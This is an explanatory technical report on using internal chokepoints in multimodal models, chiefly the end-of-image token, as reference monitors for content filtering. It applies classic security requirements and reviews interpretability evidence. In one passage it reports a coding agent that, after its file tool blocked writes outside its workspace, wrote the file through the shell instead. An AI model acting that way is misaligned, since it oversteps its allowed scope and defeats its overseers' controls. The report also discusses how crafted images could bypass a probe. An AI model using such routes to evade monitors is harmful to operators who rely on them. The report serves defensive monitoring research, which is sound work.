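# Learned chokepoints inside multimodal models as places to monitor and filter content

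## How an image reaches the words inside a multimodal model

A multimodal language model is a neural network that accepts images as well as text and replies in text, and sometimes in images too. People use such models to caption photographs, read scanned documents and answer questions about charts. An operator may want to check what an image contributes before it affects the reply. If image content passes through one known place inside the model, the operator may be able to monitor it there.

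*The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024) reported that in some models most image content reaches the text through a single internal token. That token is a chokepoint, a place that most information of some kind passes through on its way to the output. We first need to understand how an image travels through the network to judge whether a chokepoint could serve as a reference monitor (a check that covers every access, resists tampering and is small enough to verify).

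### From pixels to the next word

Serra and colleagues used a prompt made up of a photograph of a cheetah followed by the words "This animal is a". The model that completes the sentence is a decoder-only transformer, the usual design for language models. It processes a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. In text, a token is a word or a piece of one. A separate component cuts the image into small squares and supplies one token for each.

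*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) gives typical sizes for an open model built in Switzerland. The model's image tokenizer converts each block of 16 × 16 pixels into one token, so a 512 × 512 picture becomes a 32 × 32 grid of 1,024 tokens. One special marker opens the image, and another, the end-of-image token [EOI], closes it. For questions about an image, *Studying Image Tokenizers as Visual Languages in Unified Multimodal Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) arranges the sequence as opening marker, image tokens, [EOI], prompt, and then the text the model must produce. The tokens of the prompt are the question tokens. The last of them, "a" in the cheetah example, is the final token, and the model computes its next word from that position.

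Every position carries a vector from layer to layer, its residual stream. In Chameleon-7B, a model from Meta, this vector has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, write the update at layer $\ell$ for position $i$ as

$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + f_i^{\ell}$$

where $a$ is the output of the attention module and $f$ the output of a feed-forward network. The feed-forward network works on each position separately. Attention is the only module that moves information between positions, so whatever the word "cheetah" owes to the photograph arrived through attention at some layer.

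In attention, each position computes a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. Position $i$ reads position $j$ to the degree that its query matches the other's key:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij} + M_{ij})}{\sum_m \exp(s_{im} + M_{im})}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and the first index is the position of the token that is attending. The output for position $i$ is the average of the values, weighted by $A_{ij}$. The causal mask $M$ is 0 for position $i$ and earlier positions, and minus infinity for later ones. Since $\exp(-\infty) = 0$, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens.

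A toy case with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. Suppose the sequence is two image tokens, [EOI] and the word "a", and let each value be a single number that measures evidence for "cheetah". The final token "a" then reads as follows:

| Position read | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image token 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Image token 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
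| [EOI] | 1.79 | 6 | 0.6 | 3 | 1.8 |
| "a" itself | 0.69 | 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The output is 1.9, and nearly all of it comes from [EOI]. A real layer runs many such calculations in parallel, in separate "heads" (32 per layer in Chameleon-7B).

Because [EOI] comes after every image token, the mask lets it attend to the whole image. When the image comes first, the vector at [EOI] cannot depend on the question, which comes later, but it can depend on any text that precedes the image. The mask also lets "a" attend to the image tokens directly, as it does in the table with weight 0.1 each. Nothing in the architecture forces image content to pass through [EOI], so if the content concentrates there, it does so because of training.

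With several layers of attention, image information can also reach the final token through other tokens. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a direct pathway, in which the final token attends to the image tokens, from a text-mediated pathway, in which the question tokens first take in image content and the final token then attends to them.

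### Codes and features

Images enter these models in two main ways, which differ in what the image tokens encode before the transformer has done any work.

One way is to turn the picture into discrete codes, so that the transformer handles it like text in a new vocabulary. A standard tool for this is VQ-GAN, which Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020), in *Taming Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, introduced. An encoder network $E$ maps the image $x$ to a grid of vectors $\hat z_{ij}$. A codebook holds learned vectors $z_1, \dots, z_K$. For each cell of the grid, the tokenizer keeps only the index of the nearest codebook entry:

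$$s_{ij} = \arg\min_k \lVert \hat z_{ij} - z_k \rVert, \qquad \hat z = E(x)$$

A decoder network rebuilds the picture from the chosen entries, and training favours codes that let it closely reproduce the original. This training doesn't use captions, so the codes describe local appearance, and the transformer must learn to connect a patch of spots with the word "cheetah".

Discrete codes make it possible to count how much information arrives. *Can Discrete Tokens Serve as Semantically Lossless Representations of Visual Signals?* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the limit at $L \log_2 C$ bits per image patch, for $L$ codebooks of $C$ entries each. *Emu3* (2024) describes a tokenizer with one codebook of 32,768 entries, or 15 bits per token, and 4,096 tokens for a 512 × 512 image, which makes 61,440 bits for the whole image. A single residual-stream vector in the same model has 4,096 numbers,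 which take up 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. In principle, one [EOI] vector therefore has room for the complete code of the image, though this arithmetic doesn't show how much of that room a trained network can use. A chokepoint, which most of the information passes through, need not be a capacity bottleneck, which can't hold everything that arrives at it.

The other way for an image to enter the model is through a text-aligned encoder. The best known is CLIP, which pairs an image network with a caption network. Training moves each image's vector towards that of its own caption and away from those of the other captions in the batch; the original version used 400 million image–caption pairs (*An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling*, 2024). SigLIP keeps the two networks, but instead of training them to pick the right caption from the batch, it trains them to classify each image–caption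 pair separately as a match or not (*Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, 2023). *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) added captioning and self-supervised objectives. The image vectors from these encoders already represent what a picture shows in a form close to language.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, built the model LLaVA by feeding these vectors into an existing language model through one trainable matrix:

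$$H = W \cdot Z, \qquad Z = g(x)$$

Here $g$ is the CLIP encoder, $Z$ is its output and $H$ is a sequence of vectors the same size as word embeddings. The team first trained $W$ alone on 595,000 image–caption pairs, then trained $W$ and the language model together. They kept the encoder frozen throughout. The "image tokens" in such a model are continuous vectors, not drawn from a codebook.

Image codes can be discrete without being low-level. VILA-U, one of the models that Serra and colleagues tested, converts text-aligned features into discrete codes. Zou and colleagues quantised the features of a pretrained vision encoder with 16 codebooks and matched the performance of the continuous features on image understanding. Even a single tokenizer can be hard to classify. Xu and colleagues took theirs from the Emu3.5 model and describe its training as pixel reconstruction only, whereas *Emu3.5*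 (2025) reports that the developers also distilled SigLIP features into it. Some models, such as Gemma 4 12B, have no encoder and project raw image patches straight into the embedding space. Whether codes are low-level matters because Serra and colleagues suspect that low-level codes are one of the conditions under which a single-token chokepoint forms.

### Native and non-native models

The other conditions they propose concern how developers trained the model and what it can output, and a definition bundles them together. Serra and colleagues call a model native if it meets three requirements: its developers trained it from scratch on images and text, it relies on neither a pretrained language model nor a text-aligned image encoder, and it generates both images and text. Any other multimodal model is non-native. These are the models they compared:

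| Model | Pretrained language model | Image input | Generates images | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon (7B, 34B) | None | VQ-GAN codes | Yes | Native |
| Emu3 (8B) | None | VQ-GAN codes | Yes | Native |
| LLaVA-OneVision (7B) | Qwen2 | SigLIP features | No | Non-native |
| Pixtral (12B) | Mistral Nemo | Features from its own encoder | No | Non-native |
| Janus (1.3B) | DeepSeek-LLM | SigLIP features for understanding | Yes | Non-native |
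| VILA-U (7B) | LLaMA-2 | Text-aligned features made discrete | Yes | Non-native |

The native group differs from every other row in both the language model and image input columns, so comparing the groups cannot separate the effects of the two.

Other writers use "native" more loosely. *LongCat-Next* (2026) applies it to a model that handles language, vision and audio as discrete tokens in one framework. Apertus 1.5 also takes in discrete image codes, but its developers started from a finished text model and it outputs only text, so it is non-native under the stricter definition. This report uses the stricter definition from here on.

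### Three tools for tracing image content

Attention knockout stops chosen positions from reading other chosen positions. The experimenter picks a set of readers $R$ and a set of hidden positions $S$, and edits the mask:

$$\hat M_{ij} = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if } i \in R \text{ and } j \in S \\ M_{ij} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Hiding [EOI] from "a" in the toy case removes the 6 from the sum. The remaining weights become 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, and the output falls from 1.9 to 0.25. Image token 2 now contributes more, because a knockout removes one source and increases the weights of the others. Serra and colleagues describe their version as setting the weights to zero. If that happens after the normalisation, the other weights stay the same and the output is 0.1.

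The experimenter then compares the model's scores with and without the block. If the scores collapse, the model as it stands needs that connection. A small effect from a knockout is hard to interpret, because the information may have taken another route.

Activation patching copies an internal state from one input into the processing of another. Run the model on a photograph of a bee-eater, $\tilde x$, and save its vectors. Then run it on the cheetah, $x$, and at layer $\ell$ overwrite the vectors at a chosen set of positions $P$:

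$$h'_\ell(x_k) = \begin{cases} h_\ell(\tilde x_k) & \text{if } k \in P \\ h_\ell(x_k) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the model now answers "bee-eater", it was taking the animal's identity from those positions. Salazar and colleagues measure the shift with a restoration score. It compares three probabilities of the answer that belongs to the second image: $p_0$ when the model sees the first image, $p_1$ when it sees the second, and $p_{\text{patched}}$ when it sees the first with the patch in place:

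$$\text{score} = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_0}{p_1 - p_0}$$

Suppose the model gives "bee-eater" a probability of 0.02 on the cheetah photograph, 0.92 on the bee-eater photograph and 0.47 after patching. The score is (0.47 − 0.02) / (0.92 − 0.02), or one half. Patching tests whether the model uses those positions in its ordinary computation.

A model can use a pathway without needing it. When Salazar and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-4B to name objects, patching the image tokens changed the answer and patching the question tokens did not, so the model was using the direct pathway. Yet when they blocked that pathway at every layer, accuracy stayed the same on synthetic images and rose by 1.4 points on natural ones. The question tokens also held enough information about the image for the model to answer. The blocking experiment alone would have suggested that the direct pathway did not matter.

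The third tool, the linear probe, leaves the computation alone. An experimenter collects the vectors $h$ at one layer and position for many labelled images, keeps the model fixed, and fits a small classifier:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $p$ is the estimated probability that the image has some property, such as showing an animal, and training adjusts only $w$ and $b$. A probe on a vector of 4,096 numbers has 4,097 parameters, so running it on every image takes little compute. High accuracy on new images shows that the information is present at that place in a form that a weighted sum can pick out. Low accuracy is weaker evidence that the information is absent, since it may be there in a more complex form.

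Serra and colleagues tested for the presence of class information without training a classifier. They measured neighbourhood overlap by finding the 30 nearest neighbours of each image's vector and counting how many belonged to the same class as the image.

A token can contain information about an image that the model doesn't need or even use. In Janus, the overlap at [EOI] is high from the earliest layers. But when Serra and colleagues blocked attention from the text to that token, the model's score on VQAv2, a standard set of questions about images, stayed at 0.51. An operator might well be able to use a probe at Janus's [EOI] to identify what a picture contains, but a filter that blanked the token would leave the model's answers largely unchanged.

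## What security engineering requires of a point of control

Some image content bypasses Janus's [EOI], much as some memory accesses bypassed hardware checks in the operating systems of the early 1970s. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it commissioned a panel to work out how to do this safely. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out the panel's answer, the reference monitor.

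The panel worried most about a "malicious user", someone with legitimate access who writes programs to reach data above their clearance. Guarded rooms and encrypted lines don't stop someone who already has access, so the defence had to be in whatever controls the running of programs.

### Subjects, objects and references

In Anderson's scheme, a subject is anything that can access the system's resources, such as a user or a program. An object is anything a subject can access, such as data, a program, a device or a region of memory. Subjects can also be objects, since one program can stop another. A reference is one attempt by a subject to use an object in a particular way.

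An access matrix records what the system's owner has authorised. It has a row for each subject and a column for each object, and each cell lists the permitted kinds of access. Here is a small invented case:

| | Payroll file | Weather file | Backup program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | read, write | read | none |
| Forecaster | none | read, write | execute |

Write $A[s,o]$ for the cell that belongs to subject $s$ and object $o$. The monitor allows a reference of type $r$ only if

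$$r \in A[s,o]$$

When the forecaster's program tries to read the payroll file, the monitor denies access because the cell is empty. The decision doesn't depend on what the file contains or why the forecaster wants it.

Anderson placed three requirements on the hardware and software that do this checking:

- **Tamper-resistance.** The mechanism must be tamper proof. Anderson thought the reason obvious: if a program can alter the check, its verdicts are worthless.
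- **Completeness.** The mechanism must always be invoked. If the system suspends the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamper proof and small enough to analyse.
- **Verifiability.** The mechanism must be small enough for analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured". The system's security rests on this mechanism, so someone has to be able to establish that it works correctly in all cases. Otherwise nobody has grounds for certifying the system.

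In the last of these, Anderson uses "completeness" to describe the tests. When the word names a requirement, it means that the check covers every access. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), Anderson took "small enough" to mean capable of proof, and allowed for exhaustive testing if necessary.

### GCOS III

Anderson applied the requirements to a real machine, the HIS 635 with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware had a bounds register, which confined each user's program to its own stretch of memory. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) describe such a register in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. It holds a base and a bound, and the hardware accepts an address $a$ only if $0 \le a < \text{bound}$, then adds the base to it. With a base of 40,000 and a bound of 10,000, a program can reach only locations 40,000 to 49,999.

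The register looks like a small reference monitor, but it was not always invoked. User programs relied on the GCOS III supervisor to handle input and output for them, and most of GCOS III ran in a "supervisor state" in which the hardware suspended bounds checking. A user who could induce the supervisor to fetch the wrong data would therefore get it without any check.

One could count GCOS III itself as the reference monitor, since its supervisor handled those requests, but the monitor and its supporting software would then run to 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many for anyone to analyse completely. Anderson also pointed to penetration exercises that had already succeeded against the system as evidence that it was not tamper-resistant.

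So the system fails whether or not the monitor is defined to include the supervisor. The supervisor bypasses a monitor that consists only of the register, and nobody can verify a monitor that includes the supervisor.

The designers had practical reasons for the exemption. As Anderson explained, an operating system has to reach all of memory to do its job, and most machines had no convenient way to limit a service routine to the memory of the user who called it. In most systems the routine could not even identify the caller. Anderson proposed gathering the security functions into a small kernel, on hardware that checks every reference against a stored statement of the program's rights.

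### Adding security afterwards

Anderson doubted that engineers could add such a kernel to an existing design. Unless they build security in from the start, "there is little chance that it can be made secure by retrofit". Without a model of what the system has to guarantee, engineers can't tell where it needs checks or when it has enough of them. Anderson described one large system whose repair after a successful penetration took more than 250 changes and 10 to 15 person-years. Anderson estimated that an attacker could find another flaw in a system repaired this way within three person-months.

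Training produces a learned chokepoint without anyone designing it for security, and any later training may move or remove it.

Anderson allowed for an exception that fits hosted AI models better than the general case does. If users can only submit queries to a database and can't write programs, an existing machine might support a secure system, provided the mechanism checks every reference to the data and users have no other way in. Someone who sends images and questions to a multimodal model is in roughly this position. Anderson warned that such a user can still probe for flaws with nonsense parameters and out-of-sequence commands. The images sent to a multimodal model are very large parameters, and the user can set every pixel.

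Saltzer and Schroeder drew eight design principles from this kind of experience and offered them as warnings rather than absolute rules. Two of the principles closely match Anderson's requirements.

Complete mediation means that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". The rule covers start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal operation. Saltzer and Schroeder are also suspicious of any system that saves time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. A check at [EOI] has this problem when the image comes first, because one verdict on the image is reused for every question that follows.

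Economy of mechanism means keeping the design as small and simple as possible. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend this because normal use won't reveal a flaw that opens an unwanted path, since normal users don't look for such paths. Someone has to inspect the mechanism line by line, which is feasible only if it is small. Knockout experiments on ordinary inputs can miss such paths too. If blocking [EOI] ruins a model's score on ordinary questions about ordinary photographs, then ordinary traffic goes through [EOI], but someone might still be able to make an image that avoids it.

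Their principle of fail-safe defaults, that a system should list what it permits and refuse the rest, also matters for filters. A mistake in such a list usually causes a wrongful refusal, and somebody complains. If the system lists what it forbids, a mistake lets something through, possibly without anyone noticing. Filters that look for harmful images usually work the second way.

### The same terms inside a network

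Anderson's terms carry over to a multimodal model roughly as follows:

| Term | Operating system | Multimodal model |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A running program | A text position that is computing its next vector |
| Object | A file or region of memory | Image content, at the image positions or wherever attention has copied it |
| Reference | A request to read the file | Attention from one position to another, in one head of one layer |
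| Policy | The access matrix | A rule about which image content may influence the reply |
| Monitor | Kernel code that checks each request | A probe at [EOI], with code that acts on its score |

Chameleon-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so a text position can read each image token 1,024 times. For an image of 1,024 tokens, that makes about a million reads per text position. These reads aren't discrete requests, because the exponential in the attention formula is never zero and each text position therefore gives every image token at least a little weight unless the mask forbids it. Checking each read would be impractical. A chokepoint is attractive because an operator would have one vector per layer to examine. However, attention weights alone can't show whether the remaining reads have a causal effect.

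The model's attention mask is very like an access matrix. An operator could use it to enforce the rule "no text position may read an image position" exactly. But the mask controls access to positions, and a rule such as "no violent images" concerns content. Saltzer and Schroeder discussed protection based on content, giving the example of a file in which a user may see only salaries under $15,000. That rule is still exact because a salary is a number in a known field, whereas a residual stream has no separate field for violence.

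Content also moves. On the text-mediated pathway, a question token is a subject when it reads the image and an object when the final token reads it in turn. What the operator wants to control is therefore the flow of information, which is harder to control than access. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), proved how much harder. A monitor that works only by watching a system run, and stopping it before a violation, can enforce a policy $\mathcal{P}$ only if the policy has the form

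$$\mathcal{P}(\Pi) = \forall \sigma \in \Pi : \hat{\mathcal{P}}(\sigma)$$

Here $\Pi$ is the set of all runs the system can produce, $\sigma$ is a single run, and $\hat{\mathcal{P}}$ is a test that each run passes or fails by itself. Access control has this form, since a forbidden read shows up in the run where it happens. Information flow does not, because checking it requires comparing runs. To tell whether the word "cheetah" in a reply came from the photograph, we need to know what the model would have said about a different photograph. Activation patching makes this comparison, which is why it needs two inputs.

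A monitor confined to one run can still prevent the flow by enforcing a stricter rule, such as blocking every read of the image, but this also blocks legitimate uses. Schneider warns that a rule against sending messages after reading a file works only if its author has identified every way of sending a message, including those "buried deep within the bowels of the target". Nobody has a list of the ways content can reach the text in a neural network.

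The translation also reverses the direction of suspicion. Anderson's objects are files that need protection from subjects. With an image filter, the object is the image, and the filter protects the text positions from whoever supplied it. That party has considerable influence over the monitor's input, because the model computes the vector at [EOI] from their image.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) met a similar difficulty in *Ring-0 by Default* when they applied Anderson's criteria to defences for AI agents. Rules written into the prompt failed all three criteria. Checks outside the model could be tamper proof and impossible to bypass, but only on the paths they covered. In one test, a coding agent's file tool blocked writes outside the agent's workspace. In all five runs with a real model, the agent wrote the file through its command shell instead, four times after the file tool had blocked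 it. Li and colleagues also point out that a monitor that is itself a model has a further weakness, because its input includes text from the agent it is judging. A probe at [EOI] is exposed in the same way, because its input comes from inside the model, even though the code that computes the score can run where no user can touch it.

### Exact rights and uncertain judgements

Even if every image passed through one token and nobody could interfere with the check, the monitor would still need a policy for what to refuse. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), on controls for high-risk AI actions, points out that a reference monitor takes its policy as a parameter and doesn't determine what the policy should be. This causes little trouble for files, because an administrator fills in the access matrix. But deciding whether content is harmful takes judgement, and the answer can depend on the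 use. A nurse may need to ask about a photograph of a wound that would be unsuitable for a children's homework helper.

Someone also has to choose the probe score at which the filter blocks. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, defines soundness as preventing every run that violates the policy, and transparency as never stopping a run that complies. A correct monitor can achieve both with the access matrix, but when a probe's scores for violating and compliant runs overlap, choosing a threshold means trading one against the other.

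In a hypothetical batch of 10,000 images, 100 are forbidden. At a low threshold, a filter might catch 95 of them and wrongly block 2% of the acceptable images, or 198. At a higher threshold, it might catch 80 and wrongly block about 20. No setting catches all 100 and blocks nothing else. Recent work on AI agents has reached the same conclusion about other uncertain judgements. *Kairos* (2026), which places a monitor between an agent and its host computer, observes that a yes-or-no monitor that must approximate a request's origin and purpose will err towards either refusing legitimate work or letting attacks through. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) finds that deterministic monitors are incompatible with noisy predicates unless their designers add ad hoc thresholds.

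None of Anderson's requirements covers how accurately a mechanism recognises content. A mechanism could be tamper-proof, always invoked and fully analysed, and still apply a poor classifier to every image. Accuracy therefore has to be a separate condition.

### Enforcement and detection

An operator can use a filter to block or change content, a monitor in the narrower sense to raise an alarm, or an audit to examine records afterwards. Only the filter has to stop a violation before it takes effect.

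The difference depends partly on what the operator controls. Basin and colleagues separate actions that a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe. If a policy demands delivery within three seconds of a request, a mechanism can detect that the deadline has passed but can't prevent time from passing. In a multimodal model, a probe that reads [EOI] at layer 20 comes too late to stop text positions from taking information from the image at layer 5. The operator may still be able to withhold the reply, because the model doesn't output a word until the last layer has run.

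Saltzer and Schroeder discussed using detection in place of prevention, which they called "compromise recording". Their example was a flimsy filing cabinet with an unbreakable padlock, where a thief can get the papers but will leave visible damage. They noted that computer systems rarely relied on the idea, since a clever attacker can undo the damage and alter the record. Attitudes had softened by 1980, when James P. Anderson Co.'s *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* accepted that audit records were rarely complete but still designed a surveillance system around them. The system would look for unusual hours, data volumes and patterns of access. Lunt (1988), in *Automated Audit Trail Analysis and Intrusion Detection*, argued that auditing served as the last line of defence because closing every loophole was infeasible.

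A probe that is poor at enforcement can still be good at detection. Suppose a probe catches 70% of forbidden images, and that its errors are independent. Someone who submits four such images has a 76% chance of getting at least one past the probe ($1 - 0.7^4$), but a 99% chance of setting off at least one alarm ($1 - 0.3^4$), which may be enough for the operator to investigate the account. However, assuming independence makes the probe look better than it is, because an attacker who has found one image that it misses can make more like it.

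James P. Anderson Co. conceded that detection would miss small misuses by an authorised user, and that a user who gained control of the machine could suppress the records entirely. It suggested recording at several independent points, so that an intruder would have to defeat all of them. For a model, this favours treating a chokepoint as one of several sensors, preferably ones that don't fail on the same images.

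The absence of an alarm is also hard to interpret. *Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents* (2026) points out that when agents act through tools and an unobserved bypass exists, an operator can't use records of the normal path to tell a safe run from an undetected bypass. An alarm at [EOI] can therefore be informative even when some content takes another route, but the lack of one proves very little. To estimate how much the probe misses, the operator needs evidence from a source other than the probe.

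### The argument for a learned chokepoint

The argument for using a learned chokepoint as a reference monitor needs five premises. Premises 2, 4 and 5 come from Anderson's requirements. Premise 1 identifies where to put the check, and premise 3 is necessary because the policy concerns content.

1. **A chokepoint exists.** In the model in question, most image content reaches the text through one identifiable place.
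2. **All relevant content passes it.** No other route carries content that the policy covers, including when someone chooses the image or the prompt in order to find such a route.
3. **What passes can be recognised.** A check at that place can separate forbidden content from permitted content, with error rates that the operator can accept.
4. **The check cannot be subverted.** The people whose content it checks can't alter the check, the chokepoint or the vector it reads so as to defeat it.
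5. **All this can be shown.** Analysis and tests can establish premises 2 to 4 for every case the system may meet, and not only for the cases someone happened to try.

If all five requirements are met, an operator can enforce a content policy at the chokepoint. Detection requires only that enough of the relevant content passes through the chokepoint for alarms to be useful, and that the operator has a credible estimate of what the sensor misses.

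## The evidence for a single image-carrying token in Chameleon and Emu3

Premise 1, that a chokepoint exists, rests almost entirely on one study by Serra and colleagues, published at NeurIPS 2025 and revised in January 2026. They found that an [EOI] token, which they call a narrow gate, carries most image content to the text in all three native models they examined (Chameleon-7B, Chameleon-34B and Emu3), but they found no such gate in the four non-native models.

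### Image and text vectors stay apart

The study began with geometry. Image and text positions use residual-stream vectors of the same size, but a model could still keep the two kinds of content in different regions of that space. Serra and colleagues took 10,000 photographs with captions from the Flickr30k collection and compared image and text vectors at every layer, using cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

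Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In both Chameleon models, the median similarity between image and text vectors stayed below 0.10 at every layer. In Emu3, it started at 0.2 and fell to 0 in the last layers. In LLaVA, one of the non-native models, it also started at 0.2 but rose to 0.5.

Cosine similarity ignores the length of the vectors, so Serra and colleagues also ran a clustering algorithm and checked whether each cluster contained one kind of token or both. They scored the result by homogeneity:

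$$h = 1 - \frac{H(\text{kind} \mid \text{cluster})}{H(\text{kind})}$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. With equal numbers of image and text vectors, $H(\text{kind})$ is 1 bit. If half of the vectors are in clusters of a single kind and half are in evenly mixed clusters, the average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits and $h$ is 0.5. Chameleon and Emu3 scored 1 at every layer, so no cluster contained both image and text vectors. LLaVA's score fell from almost 1 to about 0.6.

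This separation rules out one simple account, in which image vectors gradually come to resemble text vectors as they pass through the layers. It doesn't establish that there is a chokepoint, because attention multiplies each vector by learned matrices before it compares or copies anything, and those matrices can move content from one region of the space to another. In Chameleon and Emu3, attention has to move content between image and text regions that stay separate in every layer, and Serra and colleagues looked for the positions where it does so.

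### Where the text positions look

"The Narrow Gate" sets two conditions for a token that passes image content to the text. Text positions must give it a large share of their attention, and its vector must hold information about what the image shows.

To measure attention they used 100 photographs of each of 100 kinds of animal from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and put the words "This animal is a" after each one. The share of attention that goes to position $j$ at layer $\ell$ is

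$$f_j^{\ell} = \frac{S_j^{\ell}}{\sum_{m \le N} S_m^{\ell}}, \qquad S_j^{\ell} = \sum_{h,\, i > N} A_{ij}^{\ell,h}$$

where $N$ is the position of [EOI] and $S_j$ adds up the attention that position $j$ receives from every text position $i$ after [EOI], in every head $h$. The shares add up to 1 over the image part of the prompt, including its markers. A share of 50% is therefore half of whatever attention the text gives to the image part. If text positions spend a tenth of their attention there, it amounts to 5% of the total.

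| Model | Token | Layers | Share of attention to the image part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | [EOI] | 2 to 6 | 40–50% |
| Chameleon-7B | [EOI] | Second half | Above 15–20% |
| Chameleon-7B | Last image token | Middle and late | 66–86% |
| Emu3 | [EOI] | After 10 | Above 30–40% |
| Emu3 | Tokens that state the image's size | Before 17 and after 30 | 10–40% |
| LLaVA | [EOI] | 0 to 13 | 10–20% |

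In Serra and colleagues' figures for Chameleon-7B, [EOI] gets at most about half of this attention, and only in the early layers. From the middle of the network onwards, the last image token gets far more than [EOI]. These figures don't support their statement that [EOI] attracts the majority of this attention in native models. Based on attention alone, the monitor would go on the last image token.

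### What the vectors contain

To test the second condition, Serra and colleagues used neighbourhood overlap, a measure from Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*. The idea is that if a vector represents what an image shows, then images of the same thing should have vectors that lie close together. For $n$ images, the overlap at layer $\ell$ is

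$$\chi_k^{\ell} = \frac{1}{nk} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| \mathcal{N}_k^{\ell}(i) \cap \mathcal{N}^{gt}(i) \right|$$

where $\mathcal{N}_k^{\ell}(i)$ is the set of the $k$ images whose vectors are nearest to that of image $i$, and $\mathcal{N}^{gt}(i)$ is the set of images that share its true label.

Here is an invented case with six images, $k = 2$, and vectors of just one number each:

| Image | Vector | Two nearest | Same class |
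|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah A | 1 | Cheetah B, Cheetah C | 2 of 2 |
| Cheetah B | 2 | Cheetah A, Cheetah C | 2 of 2 |
| Cheetah C | 6 | Bee-eater A, Bee-eater B | 0 of 2 |
| Bee-eater A | 7 | Cheetah C, Bee-eater B | 1 of 2 |
| Bee-eater B | 9 | Bee-eater C, Bee-eater A | 2 of 2 |
| Bee-eater C | 10 | Bee-eater B, Bee-eater A | 2 of 2 |

Nine of the twelve neighbours match, so the overlap is 0.75. Random neighbours would give 0.4, because two of the other five images share each image's class. In the real experiment, with 10,000 images in 100 classes and $k = 30$, random neighbours would give about 0.01.

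In Chameleon-7B, the overlap at [EOI] is near 0 for the first five layers, then rises quickly and stays above 0.4 from layer 9 to the end. This means that, on average, at least 12 of an image's 30 nearest neighbours show the same kind of animal as the image does. For comparison, Doimo and colleagues measured 0.72 at the output of ResNet152, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs, though they used 300 classes with 300 images each. In Chameleon-34B, the overlap at [EOI] passes 0.4 after layer 16. Emu3's overlap is just over 0.25.

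The ordinary image tokens in Chameleon-7B show the opposite trend. Their average overlap rises to about 0.2 at layer 8, then falls and stays below 0.1 from layer 15 onward. These averages understate the information the image tokens hold together, since a token for a patch of sky can't be expected to identify the animal in the image.

The last image token draws 66–86% of the attention in the middle and late layers, but its overlap is near zero throughout. The overlap is also near zero for the 32nd image token, which draws a lot of attention between layers 5 and 10, and for Emu3's size tokens. Heavy attention to a token is therefore poor evidence that the token contains information about the image.

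The likely explanation is that these tokens are attention sinks. The attention weights in each head must add up to 1, so they have to go somewhere even when no token is relevant, and trained models often put most of the weight on a few tokens regardless of content. Such a token adds little to the head's output if its value vector is small. For example, a token with weight 0.8 and a value vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.08, while one with weight 0.2 and a value vector of length 3 contributes 0.6.

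*See What You Are Told* (2025) described sinks among the image tokens of multimodal models and concluded that they contribute little to the output. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, measured this contribution in four models. Sinks held 29–77% of the attention within the image but supplied only 3–16% of the attention output, measured by vector length. When the team edited the sinks' keys so that they no longer attracted attention, accuracy changed by three points at most. The Gemma 4 models were an exception, as their image sinks had values of ordinary size and removing them changed the output. The comparison did not include Chameleon, so it is a guess that its last image token works the same way.

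One result from Serra and colleagues suggests that the token isn't purely an attention sink. When they blocked the text from attending to Chameleon-7B's last image token, the model represented the animal's class as well as before, but its score for captioning photographs fell by a third, from 0.48 to 0.32. The token may carry information that a caption needs and a class label doesn't, or the loss may be a side effect of removing so much attention at once.

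Overlap can also miss information that occupies only a few directions in the vector, because it depends on distances across all 4,096 numbers, which such information may barely change. A low overlap therefore doesn't rule out that the class is there, though a high one is good evidence that it is. Class labels are also a narrow test of content, so Serra and colleagues repeated the measurement on photographs from MS-COCO, another captioned collection. They replaced the labels with the neighbours that a separate text encoder finds among the captions. [EOI] again stood out in the native models, so its vector reflects more of the scene than the main object's name.

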